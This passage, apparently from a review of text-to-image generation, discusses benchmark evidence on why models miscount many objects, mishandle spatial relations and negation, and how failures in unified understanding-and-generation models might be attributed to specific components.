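Large numbers of objects remain difficult even in plain prompts. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested FLUX.2 [klein], whose text encoder is the language model Qwen3-4B. For requests between 12 and 30, people counted exactly the requested number in 10 of 80 pictures. The older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got the number right in 4% of its pictures. For requests of 20, 25 and 30, people's median counts were 19, 20 and 9, while automatic detectors gave medians between 1 and 6. An experimenter who relied on the detectors would have concluded that the requested number had no effect, although people's median count for 20 was off by only one.

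The cause may be in the generator. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) suggest that objects merge when they land in the same place. Suppose that a picture has room for M separate objects and the generator places n of them independently at random. The expected number that remain visible is

M · [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With M = 100, a request for 10 objects loses about 0.4 of an object on average, while a request for 50 loses about 10.5, roughly 24 times as many, even if the text encoder passes on the number perfectly. The losses shrink if the generator coordinates the objects' positions. In the tests, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for two looser layouts.

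This agrees with the explanation but doesn't prove it, as Wadhwa and colleagues accept. Merging can't explain pictures with too many objects. It also predicts that losses grow almost with the square of the number requested, whereas Vatsa and colleagues report that counting errors grow with that number raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5. Merging is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

#### Spatial relations

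Image generators still fail on ordinary spatial prompts fairly often. In January 2026, *Everything in Its Place* gave Google's Nano Banana an overall score of 61.7% and GPT-Image-1 60.5%. Nano Banana's scores in ten areas ranged from 31.8% to 82.2%, so these models could usually handle some kinds of spatial relations but not others. Both models now have successors, and the results in GenOlympiad suggest that the newer models still fail on the hardest spatial prompts.

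#### Negation

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of openly available generators on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Average accuracy for colours was 85.0% on plain prompts and 31.3% on negated ones. For statements about whether two objects are near each other, accuracy hardly changed (45.8% and 43.2%). In 41.5% of all failed statements, plain and negated, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

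When an image generator draws a red cup for the prompt "a non-red cup", the result shows that the word "red" affected the picture and the negation did not, but it doesn't show where the negation was lost. A correct picture is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored "non-red" entirely would draw cups in various colours and often pass. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that prompts that don't mention colour would show how often this happens, but they leave that test for later.

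They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, an encoder trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy was 14.9%, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary encoder, but the two versions ran at different guidance scales, so the encoders' effects can't be isolated. Even at the same scale, similar scores would not rule out the original encoder as a cause of the failures, because the generator had never learned to respond to the distinctions that NegationCLIP makes.

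Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, included commercial generators. They drew each scene with and without the negation and used three automatic judges to score how clearly the unwanted thing appeared:

sensitivity = score with the plain prompt − score with the negated prompt

A perfect generator would score 1, and one that ignores negation would score about 0. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027.

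These numbers are tiny partly because of the automatic judges. CLIP, one of the three, gave almost the same score whether or not the prompt contained a negation, differing by at most 0.004 on average. People who looked at pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image judged 6.2% of the pairs to be complete successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic judges. But they still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts.

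The generators almost never did the opposite of what the prompts asked, which was to leave the thing out when the prompt included it and draw it when the prompt excluded it. This is weak evidence of how well they understand negation, because doing the opposite requires both errors and they rarely made the first.

Negation therefore remained a common failure in late 2026, at least for open models and GPT-Image-1.5. Neither study tested GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro, which might do better.

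### One network for recognising and drawing

Some newer models can both answer questions about pictures and draw them. They have no separate guiding model, so a failure has to come from within the system, though that system may still have distinct parts. *What Generation Knows* (2026) explains that many of these models use one encoder, such as CLIP, to understand pictures and another, which keeps more visual detail, to generate them. In others, such as BAGEL and Qwen-Image, a large language model is connected to a separate image-making part. *GIR-Bench* (2025) identifies the narrow connection between the two as one likely cause of failure. Models like these are much closer to a text encoder with a generator than the phrase "single network" suggests.

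*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tests models by asking for the same thing twice, once in words and once as a picture, and finds a clear difference in accuracy. The gap grows as weak models improve, then shrinks once models do well overall. Part of any such gap may come from the test format, since a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question but is very unlikely to draw exactly 14 birds by luck.

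*GIR-Bench* describes a more specific failure. A model could draw the Charging Bull, a well-known American statue, when the prompt named it, but not when it had to work out from the prompt which statue was meant. If the model can also identify the statue when someone asks in words, the failure lies in using that answer to draw.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes the opposite case, a model that drew well-known artworks accurately but made over seven times as many factual errors when it described them in words. Someone who tested this model only with questions would have wrongly concluded that it had no information about what the artworks looked like. A correct answer in either form shows that the information is somewhere in the model, even if the answer in the other form is wrong.

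For these models, attribution means finding out which step failed. One could ask the model to describe the intended picture in detail, check the description, and then have the same model draw from it. If the description is wrong, the model probably misunderstood the prompt, although *Modal Aphasia* shows that it might only be bad at describing the picture. If the description and the new picture are both right, the model could draw the scene but had not worked it out before drawing. If only the description is right, the drawing step is the likelier cause. This would be a cleaner test than the prompt rewriting in *GenOlympiad*, where a different model wrote the new prompts and may have added knowledge that the image model lacked.
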